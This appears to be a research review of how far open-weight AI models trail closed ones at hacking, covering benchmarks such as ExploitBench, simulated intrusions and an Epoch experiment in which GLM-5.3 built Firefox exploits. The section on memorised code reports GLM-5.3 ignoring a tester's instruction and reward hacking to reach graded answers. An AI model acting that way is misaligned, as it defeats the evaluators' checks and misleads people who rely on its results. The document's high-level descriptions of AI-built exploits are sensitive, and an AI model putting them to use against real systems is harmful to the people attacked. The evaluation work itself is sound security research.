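The research group Epoch AI found the opposite. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used this index and put the average general lag since January at four months, up from three months in October 2025. On Epoch's separate hacking index, however, GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Alexander Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

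The general figure is an average over several months of releases, while the hacking figure describes one model, so the two are not strictly comparable. But Epoch and CAISI also disagree about GLM-5.3 itself. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, cites a CAISI estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier.

Figures from different organisations also can't be safely combined. Counting Epoch's six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives the closed frontier of roughly February, when Opus 4.6 came out. AISI and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2 at that level. Together, these figures would mean that Z.ai made almost no progress between the two versions, which is hard to believe. More likely, Epoch's index rewards different skills or puts open-weight models at a disadvantage.

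### Why the estimates differ

Easy tests hide how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On a set of high-school mathematics problems, CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent and the closed Mythos Preview scored 95.0 per cent. Anyone who used only that test would conclude that the open-weight model had caught up. Hacking tasks that most models can solve would give the same impression, while a test with one very hard step can make a model look further behind than it is on most work.

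Another weakness of public tests is that developers can tune a model to them, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had kept private.

Lbath and colleagues used twelve security benchmarks to reduce the influence of any single test. They collected the record scores of closed and open-weight models since 2024, fitted a common trend and found that the open-weight records trailed by about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. This estimate covers almost three years of releases, so it could easily exceed the lag of the latest models.

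They also looked for work on real software, where the delays were longer. One milestone was an agent that finds vulnerabilities without human help and is right more often than not. The first system of any kind reached it around June 2025, and the first to use an open-weight model did so about 10 months later, in April 2026. For agents whose findings are correct as often as an expert's, roughly nine times in ten, the delay was almost 14 months, from August 2025 to October 2026.

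Those two delays run until the first documented use, which may come long after the model's release. The October milestone belonged to a harness running DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had been available since about April. So about six of the 14 months passed after the weights were public, while people built something with them and wrote it up. For this reason, Lbath and colleagues call these delays upper bounds.

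The number of tokens matters as well. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model solves half the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex this was 3.1 hours. When the testers let it retry its failures with 10 million tokens, it rose to 10.5 hours. The best models' figure had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress:

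log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

The open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5, was only 5.7 months behind. With a gap that small, an attacker who spends freely on an open-weight model could do better than a tester who ran the leading closed model on a small budget. Attackers have no reason to keep to the equal budgets that make a test fair.

The estimated lag also depends on which release dates are compared. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Mythos Preview, the best closed model at hacking, had no general release. In April, it became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The lag is 3.6 months if measured from Anthropic's announcement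 of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the planned release of K3's weights. Counting only closed models that the public could use would give a later starting date and a shorter lag.

However, one success in ten is a generous definition of "comparable". On average, K3 reached step 17, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview on either measure, so the full length of its lag behind that model could not yet be determined.

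The choice of comparison model can change the estimated lag by months, even with the same data. AISI matched V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 on the short tasks and reported a lag of five months. Clark read the same results as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025. That would put the lag between five and about eight months.

### A small test on unpublished vulnerabilities

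In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (April 2026), the security researcher Noah Lebovic tested models on ten scenarios based on unpublished vulnerabilities, so the models could not have memorised the answers. He and his colleagues had found the vulnerabilities themselves, including one that allowed attackers to take over accounts at a major American bank. A model gets full marks only if it finds and exploits the vulnerability on its own, within 5 million or 25 million tokens.

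GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, outperformed Opus 4.6. Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 only a few weeks earlier, so on this test it overtook a leading closed model within about two months. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1.

Lebovic was answering a White House memorandum from the day before about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. According to the memorandum, models that foreign developers distil without permission appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but do not reproduce their full performance. GLM-5.1, which is allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than that model on flaws that no public benchmark contains. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from another Chinese series, also did better than Opus 4.6 on these flaws. A small Qwen model, which has a compressed version that runs on a laptop, beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

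Lebovic accepts that the memorandum would have been right a few months earlier. The large model from the previous Qwen generation had good public scores but did very badly on his test, and the small ones could not complete it.

Ten scenarios are too few to settle much, and the models' results varied considerably between them. Lebovic also warns that the small Qwen model is not a general substitute for Opus. On AISI's 70 tasks, which cover more kinds of work, GLM-5.1's successor matched Opus 4.6 but did not beat it. Still, the ten-scenario test makes it hard to argue that open-weight models only appear close because their developers train for public benchmarks.

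### What a number of months leaves out

The lag between open-weight and closed models does not measure how dangerous the open-weight models are. In 2019, an open-weight model could have matched the best closed model on the day of its release and still been of little use to a hacker. Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier in July 2026, yet UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

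The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the best models improve. If the length of task they can handle doubles every 5.7 months, a model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks half as long. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a slower pace for the whole period since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months. At that pace, a model 5.7 months behind could handle tasks about two-thirds as long.

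Past lags are a poor guide to the next one. AISI cautioned that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Closed models have since jumped again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody can tell from the July figures when an open-weight model will solve this range. Evaluators can also measure a lag only once the open-weight model is out, when the time it gave people to prepare has already passed. For example, CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights became available.

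"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, which could change the lag considerably. If K3's success rate on the range is one in ten and that of the best public closed models is six or seven in ten, an attacker who can keep trying undetected would need 22 attempts with K3 for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and two or three with a closed model. Since attempts with an open-weight model can be cheap, this difference hardly matters. But if the first failed attempt raises the alarm and locks the attacker out, the closed model is six or seven times as likely to succeed. Ten attempts per model are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the example shows why the lag may be longer on a defended network than on an undefended one.

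Release dates are also a poor guide to when a particular attacker gets a capability. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Commey models the wait for an adequate substitute as ending when the first of several routes succeeds, including theft, resold access to a closed model and a rival's release. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding per month, their rates add. Suppose a criminal group would wait an average of six months for a suitable open-weight model and twelve for stolen access to a closed one. The rates are two and one per year, which add to three, so the average wait for whichever comes first is four months.

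Other groups will wait longer than the release dates suggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and people without the chips to run it can't use its weights, so Commey separates the date when people can download a model from the date when they can use it effectively. Commey also judges whether a model is "adequate" separately for each task. A model can be a good substitute for finding vulnerabilities but a bad one for carrying out an intrusion alone. AISI found roughly this pattern when GLM-5.2 kept up on short tasks but stalled on the long one.

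## What can GLM-5.3 and later open-weight models do in outside tests?

GLM-5.3 can turn known flaws in a heavily defended browser engine into working exploits, which earlier open-weight models had failed to do. It has also completed some simulated intrusions. It is nearly as good at building exploits as the best closed models of April 2026, but newer closed models are well ahead of it, especially on long attacks.

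### Why GLM-5.3 became the test case

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later, after a round of safety testing. The model was a candidate for the one people had been warning about for four months, before it existed. Brockman had linked to its launch page when he made his dated prediction. Z.ai also invited comparison with Anthropic. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe the launch as a challenge to the restricted access around Mythos. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools as well.

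*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observed that the model lent credibility to both sides of the debate. Z.ai accepted that the weights might be dangerous when it delayed their release, and the eventual release let anyone test whether they were.

GLM-5.3 is also easy to compare with GLM-5.2 because the two differ only in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, though a download count is weak evidence of how many people use a model or what they use it for.

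Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The ability was therefore not simply an accident, but both accounts may be true if practice at finding flaws improved the model's exploit-building more than Z.ai intended.

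### Z.ai's own scores

Z.ai published results on three hacking benchmarks. According to an August headline, GLM-5.3 rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the Anthropic model in Z.ai's comparison is Fable 5 "with fallback". That label suggests that another model handled the requests Fable 5 declined. If so, the Fable 5 scores may understate what Anthropic's best models could do with their safeguards off.

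| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 (with fallback) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours (of 869 tasks) | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (of 869 tasks) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 leads only on CyberGym, the easiest of the three benchmarks. Each of its 1,507 tasks gives the model a known bug in a real C or C++ project and asks for an input that makes the program fail detectably. The model does not have to find a new bug or turn the known one into a working attack. Z.ai ran each task once, so chance could move the score by about a percentage point, which is more than GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5. Every model in the table scores between 77 and 85 per cent, so the benchmark now barely separates them.

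CyberGym scores also depend on how much the tester tells the model. The consultancy noze, in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), points out that the older model GPT-4.1 solved 3.45 per cent of tasks at the level with the least information and 17.12 per cent at the level with the most. Z.ai's model card does not give the level for its score.

The order changes on the two benchmarks that require an exploit. ExploitGym covers ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many of its tasks as GLM-5.2, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved twice as many as GLM-5.3. When Z.ai tripled the time limit, GLM-5.3's total rose by 24 per cent and those of the two closed models rose by about 36 per cent. A model that gains more from extra time has an advantage on long attacks, where GLM-5.3 is weakest.

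A time limit also favours faster models. Z.ai put GLM-5.3's speed at 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3's at 40, so K3 could produce about as much text in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two. GLM-5.3 led by 105 tasks to 36 when both models had two hours, and still led by 105 to 70 when K3 had six. Lee and Brumley (2026) object to time limits for this reason. Their benchmark, *ExploitBench*, instead limits the number of turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool.

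Z.ai also offers evidence from real software. On launch day it opened a public register of flaws found with GLM models, which listed 2,436 findings in mid-August. Outsiders could examine only the 53 that Z.ai had disclosed, because it was keeping the rest private while maintainers worked on fixes. noze also found that one security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56 per cent of the findings and that two university laboratories had submitted several hundred more. The register therefore shows what teams of specialists achieved with the models rather than what a model can do alone.

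### From a crash to a working exploit

Finding a crash is far short of breaking into a system. When models searched freely for new bugs in CyberGym, they produced 759 crashes. People checked these by hand and found nine distinct zero-days, about one for every 84 crashes. An attacker would still need a working exploit to use any of them.

ExploitBench measures the distance between the two. Lee and Brumley chose 41 flaws in V8 because its makers have protected it unusually well. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete working exploit for one of these flaws, even though a fix is already public. The benchmark divides the work into 16 achievements in five tiers:

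1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of the program.
2. It triggers the bug.
3. It gains control over memory inside V8's protective enclosure.
4. It extends that control beyond the enclosure.
5. It takes over what the program does next. The highest achievement here is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes.

A program checks each achievement by running the submitted code, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success.

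In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found that the eight publicly available models they tested usually reached the faulty code and triggered a crash but got no further. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which is restricted, achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Three organisations have since published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its results on 30 October, and the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported them alongside the other two organisations' scores in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*.

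| Tester | Average score out of 16 | Per cent | How the tester counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run | 0.61 | 3.8 | One attempt per task |
| Japan's institute, after changing its harness | 8.34 | 52.1 | One attempt per task |
| Z.ai | 8.70 | 54.4 | Everything achieved across three revisions of a task |
| CAISI, 17 September | about 9.8 | about 61 | Best of three attempts |

The scores agree well except in the first row. CAISI's score is probably the highest because CAISI kept the best of three attempts. Two government bodies got results similar to those of Z.ai, which had an obvious interest in a high score.

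The first row shows how easily a test can underestimate a model. Japan's institute initially found GLM-5.3 much worse at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, which had averaged 2.80 points. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. Staff then changed three harness settings that affected how the model's reasoning was handled from one turn to the next, and its score rose nearly fourteenfold. GLM-5.2 gained much less from the same changes, reaching 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it can't tell which one mattered.

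After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached the top tier on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute did not retest Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so GLM-5.3's actual lead over it may be smaller.

An average score doesn't show how often a model completes an exploit. Arbitrary code execution earns all 16 points, so the seven complete exploits contributed 2.7 points to GLM-5.3's average of 8.34, and partial progress accounted for the other two-thirds. That average, 52 per cent of the maximum, is in the same range as Mythos Preview's, which CAISI had earlier put at 57.2 per cent, but Mythos Preview completed 18 exploits to GLM-5.3's 7. The comparison of complete exploits is rough because Lee and Brumley used a different harness from the Japanese institute's, but complete exploits matter more to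 an attacker than average scores do.

The whole Japanese run took 74 hours of computing and would have cost about $679 at list prices, or about $97 for each of the seven complete exploits when failed attempts are included.

Japan's institute listed several limits. It tested V8 on its own, whereas a real browser has further layers of protection around the engine. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did compromise complete Firefox releases in a separate experiment. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen analyses of them, or even exploits, during training. The grader also confirms what the submitted code achieved without showing which flaw it used. noze cites a finding from Lee and Brumley's paper that, depending on the model, only 36 to 83 per cent of achievements used the flaw that the task was about,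 and in the rest the model had found another way in. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which particular flaws a model can exploit, although an attacker could use either route.

### Do independent testers agree with Anthropic?

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. The model built working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two-point difference is too small to mean much unless the tests were very large. If every attempt were independent, it would take about 2,300 attempts with each model for a gap of that size to exceed two standard errors.

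Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding a cheap rival dangerous. But the finding also hurts its business, because customers learn from it that they can download a model nearly as good as one Anthropic would not sell them.

CAISI's results support Anthropic's main finding, that GLM-5.3 has roughly Mythos Preview's ability. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI also estimated a lag of four months. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the estimate implies that the two models are roughly equal in ability. Barry's estimate of the lag, based on Epoch's hacking index, is longer and would put GLM-5.3 at an earlier and weaker level.

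CAISI is part of the US government, which is a rival of China. The Japanese institute is harder to suspect of bias because it had recently reached a more reassuring conclusion. On 2 October, after comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3, partly because others had reported that the new model was stronger, and published a very different result four weeks later. Its tests confirm that GLM-5.3 can build serious exploits, but they did not include Mythos, so they do not confirm that the two models are equally capable.

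Nobody in this group found that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of the same month. Z.ai's own figures rule out a match on exploits, since GLM-5.3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20 points on ExploitBench.

### Completing an intrusion

In October, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, examined whole intrusions using 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to exploit flaws, choose between routes through a network, and recover from mistakes.

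GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 tasks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in those three, the model started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, coordinated work across several machines and extracted the target data. It also wrote its own scripts and repaired them when they failed. It refused none of the tasks.

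Counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard, because the model may have failed at it many times. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the results do not give an exact ratio, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 23 and 90 per cent.

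Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. That gap is twice CAISI's estimate of the lag for hacking overall, and it fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 fell further behind on a long attack than on short tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular similarly reports that GLM-5.2 did best on small, self-contained problems and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research.

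This helps explain why the autumn's results differ. Anthropic mostly reported on exploits, where GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, while Irregular reported on whole attacks and compared GLM-5.3 with a newer closed model. A criminal who already knows how to move through a network could use GLM-5.3 just for exploits. Someone without that experience would need it to carry out the whole attack, which it usually fails to do.

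### Memorised code and ignored instructions

In one set of tests, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed the successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of them, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for a conclusion the model had already reached.

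This broke no rules, but it makes the test easier than finding real vulnerabilities. A model that has memorized a program's original code can spot what the tester changed. A real vulnerability is usually already in the original, so memorizing the code would not expose it in the same way. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the memorized code is in the model's weights. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the comparison between GLM-5.3 and its rivals may still hold even if all their scores are too high.

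In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the violation. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting a result that earns credit while breaking the rules that give it value.

This is a serious defect for anyone deciding whether to trust the model with their own systems. It matters less for misuse, because attackers rarely care how a model gets its answer. An unreliable model could still make an attack fail, for example by ignoring an instruction to avoid a machine that would trigger an alarm.

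### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI appears to have released Kimi K3's weights, which it had promised by 27 July. Maier (2026) called K3 an open-weight model without qualification in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 26 October, but wrote that Moonshot still only intended to release the weights of K3's successor.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 before that deadline, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They therefore based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, where it scored 32 per cent, which makes the estimate less certain than those for other models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

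K3 completed one run of "The Last Ones", an undefended simulated network, but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, which requires defeating the defences of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. This suggests that building exploits and completing intrusions are partly separate skills. Many small companies have networks defended more like the simulation than like V8, so a low ExploitBench score is weak evidence that they are safe from a model.

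K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October, is K3 with much more post-training. This time the company tried to limit the model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that it removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments but kept general coding. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions, but still did better than K3.

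Both scores are near the top of the scale, where differences tend to shrink, so a harder test might show a larger effect. ExploitBench would be a good choice because K3's score on it is already public.

Filtering out hacking material did not noticeably damage K3.1 Pro's coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming work, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Lambert had guessed that most hacking skill comes from being very good at coding, and K3.1 Pro fits that guess, since it was better at hacking than K3 despite the filtering. If that holds for other models, a developer that wants a first-rate coding model can use filtering to slow the growth of its hacking ability but probably can't stop it.

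Moonshot promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Its announcement and Maier's article both predate the deadline, so neither shows whether the company met it.

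## How much can attackers gain from public information?

A model that anyone can download contains a lot of general security knowledge. In autumn 2026, one such model built attacks on Firefox from fixes that the browser's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet shipped. It also found an unpublished flaw. But no model has a particular company's passwords or network layout until someone supplies them or the model gets into the network and finds them.

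### Four kinds of information

| Information | Example | What a downloaded model can do |
|---|---|---|
| General security knowledge | How a common type of flaw arises | Contains much of it from training |
| Published flaws and fixes | A correction in last week's browser code | Contains some older ones; can often infer the flaw behind a newer fix that someone shows it |
| Unpublished flaws | A mistake in the same code that nobody has reported | Can sometimes discover them, if it has the software to examine |
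| Private facts about a target | A firm's network layout or staff passwords | Cannot know them from its weights |

General knowledge is the least worrying of the four, because textbooks and search engines offer it too. A model can work with flaws and fixes published after its training ended, because the harness can fetch them or the user can paste them in. So it matters little in practice that the weights of a model released in August contain nothing about a fix from October.

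Public information can reveal unpublished software flaws, but not private facts such as a company's passwords. A flaw in Firefox is present in every copy of the program and in its public source code, where anyone skilled enough can find it, and better models will find more such flaws. A password of 12 letters and digits chosen at random has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and the most capable model has no better chance of guessing it than the simplest program.

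An attacker has to get private facts from the target, or buy them from someone who already has them. In cyber ranges, models learn the layout of simulated networks by exploring from inside, but exploring a real network can set off alarms. An attacker can study software on his own machines for as long as he likes, and if he uses an open-weight model, no outside company sees him do it.

### GPT-4 with and without a description

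*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured how much a public description of a flaw helps a model. "One-day" is another name for an N-day. The researchers collected 15 real flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE database (the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and one from an academic paper. They gave each model the same simple 91-line harness and let it attack isolated copies of the software.

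GPT-4, a closed model, exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts when it had their public descriptions. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 per cent). GPT-3.5 and all eight open-weight models, which included versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, exploited none even with the descriptions.

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. Their figures suggest that the description did more than help GPT-4 find the flaw. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. If the description only helped with finding flaws, one would expect GPT-4 to have exploited about four of the five. Five cases are too few to be sure, but a good description probably also helps a model choose what kind of attack to try.

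GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memory of that data does not explain the result. However, it could search the web and may have read other people's accounts of some flaws. Each successful exploit cost an average of $8.80, compared with a rough estimate of $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

A year later, the gap between results with and without a description looked smaller. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), a test on flaws in web applications, the best agents using GPT-4o exploited up to 25 per cent of the flaws when given a description and 13 per cent without one. The tasks and agents differed from those in Fang and colleagues' study, so the results don't measure improvement since then. *CVE-Bench* calls its second condition the "zero-day setting", although the flaws were public and the testers had withheld the descriptions. A high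 score in such a setting would show that a model can find a flaw without a hint, but not that it had found anything new. The same caution applies to follow-up work by Fang's group, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits with extending the result to unpublished flaws by using teams of agents.

### What a fix reveals

A software fix shows where the flaw was. Security researchers have worked backwards from fixes for decades, but the work was slow and needed rare skills, which gave everyone else time to update. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days (flaws that already have a fix). Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic cite that figure as background in their June 2026 study, which measured how much of the delay AI removes.

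They used two sets of recent patches. The first was 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, for which the models could see the source code changes. The second was 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft keeps that source code private, so the models had to work from the finished programs and Microsoft's short public notices.

| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
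| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected version. It built all eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those and turned one of the "unlikely" ones into a full exploit. Companies that use these ratings to decide which updates can wait should probably trust them less.

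Both tests were narrower than a real attack. The Firefox test, like ExploitBench, used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user, so an attacker must first gain that access some other way. Xiao and colleagues' summary also overstates their results. They write that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but Mythos Preview produced exploits for fewer than half of the patches in either set.

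Every model in the study was closed, and Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for the test. The findings' relevance to open weights depended on how soon an open-weight model could match those results. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released eight days after the study, matched Opus 4.6 on other short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 had built only one of the Firefox exploits, so the threat from published fixes was real but small at that level.

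### Six Firefox releases, about $1,000 each

In October, Epoch AI ran the experiment with an open-weight model and a complete browser. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and labels them as ordinary improvements so that they do not stand out. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and the information public on its release day, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model then worked alone. It recognised which changes concerned security, chose which flaws to use and decided how to combine them.

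GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. Someone with that access could also steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person logged in to websites.

Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12. A successful attack on one release cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost Epoch more than $100,000. The larger sum covered preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so that the model could not look up anything published after the release. An attacker would not need that environment, since he would be attacking today's version with today's information. He would still have to get a harness working, and his first few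 attempts might fail, so his starting cost would be somewhere between the two figures. Each attack after that would cost closer to $1,000.

Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources. The imitation is partly fair because the model did most of the technical work, but skilled researchers designed the set-up around it. The experiment did not test whether a novice could have got as far.

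Flaws revealed by published fixes were not enough on their own to attack the later Firefox releases. Like other modern browsers, Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that let an attacker out as notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing, the standard automated method of feeding a program many odd inputs. All the successful attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined a flaw from a published fix with an unpublished one that GLM-5.3 found by itself. KIberblick reports that the model found the unpublished flaw again in every attempt.

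This makes the result more alarming in one respect, because GLM-5.3 could supply the half of an attack that was missing from the public information. But the result is less alarming if several of the six attacks relied on the same hidden flaw, since they would not be independent successes and one repair could have stopped them. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but it is not known whether they would work against the new version.

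The same approach failed against Google Chrome, on which Epoch also spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues rightly do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that a capable model with access to published fixes will not always produce a working attack. GLM-5.3 had already exploited some known flaws in V8 when testers ran V8 on its own, so Chrome's other layers may have stopped the attack.

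*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla found signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models had discovered and Mozilla had fixed. This supports Epoch's result less strongly than a replication would, but Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate how easy its browser is to attack.

### Do models only repeat public knowledge?

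In 2024, it was reasonable to argue that releasing an open-weight model added almost no risk because the model only repeated what an attacker could already find with a search engine. Eight open-weight models tested that year could not exploit a single flaw, even when given its description.

GLM-5.3 appears to have done more than repeat known attacks. Its weights were public before the first of the six Firefox releases Epoch used came out, so it is very unlikely to have memorised attacks on them. Nobody had published the second flaw, so the model could not have looked it up. In April, Lebovic's small test on unpublished vulnerabilities had already suggested the same about two other Chinese open-weight models.

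A larger search of this kind used closed models. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on simulated copies of 2,849 recently created smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. None had a known vulnerability. Both models found two new ones and built exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. The profit is small and two flaws in almost 3,000 contracts is a low yield, but no one had told the models where to look or whether any flaws existed.

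A weaker version of the argument is still true. Everything GLM-5.3 used to attack Firefox was available to anyone: the browser, its source code and the fixes. A human expert with the same material could have done the same work, but the model did it for about $1,000 and within two days. Its marginal risk should therefore be judged against how many people can do this work and what they charge, not against what a search engine provides. A government agency that already employs such experts gains some speed, but a criminal group that could never have hired one gains much more.

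The argument still holds for private facts. No result described here suggests that a model can work out a particular company's passwords or network layout from public material.

### A working exploit still needs a victim

Lambert used the Firefox experiment to illustrate that finding an exploit is only one of several steps needed before an attack does any harm. An attacker with Epoch's exploit would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Lambert thinks this is doable and could have serious consequences.

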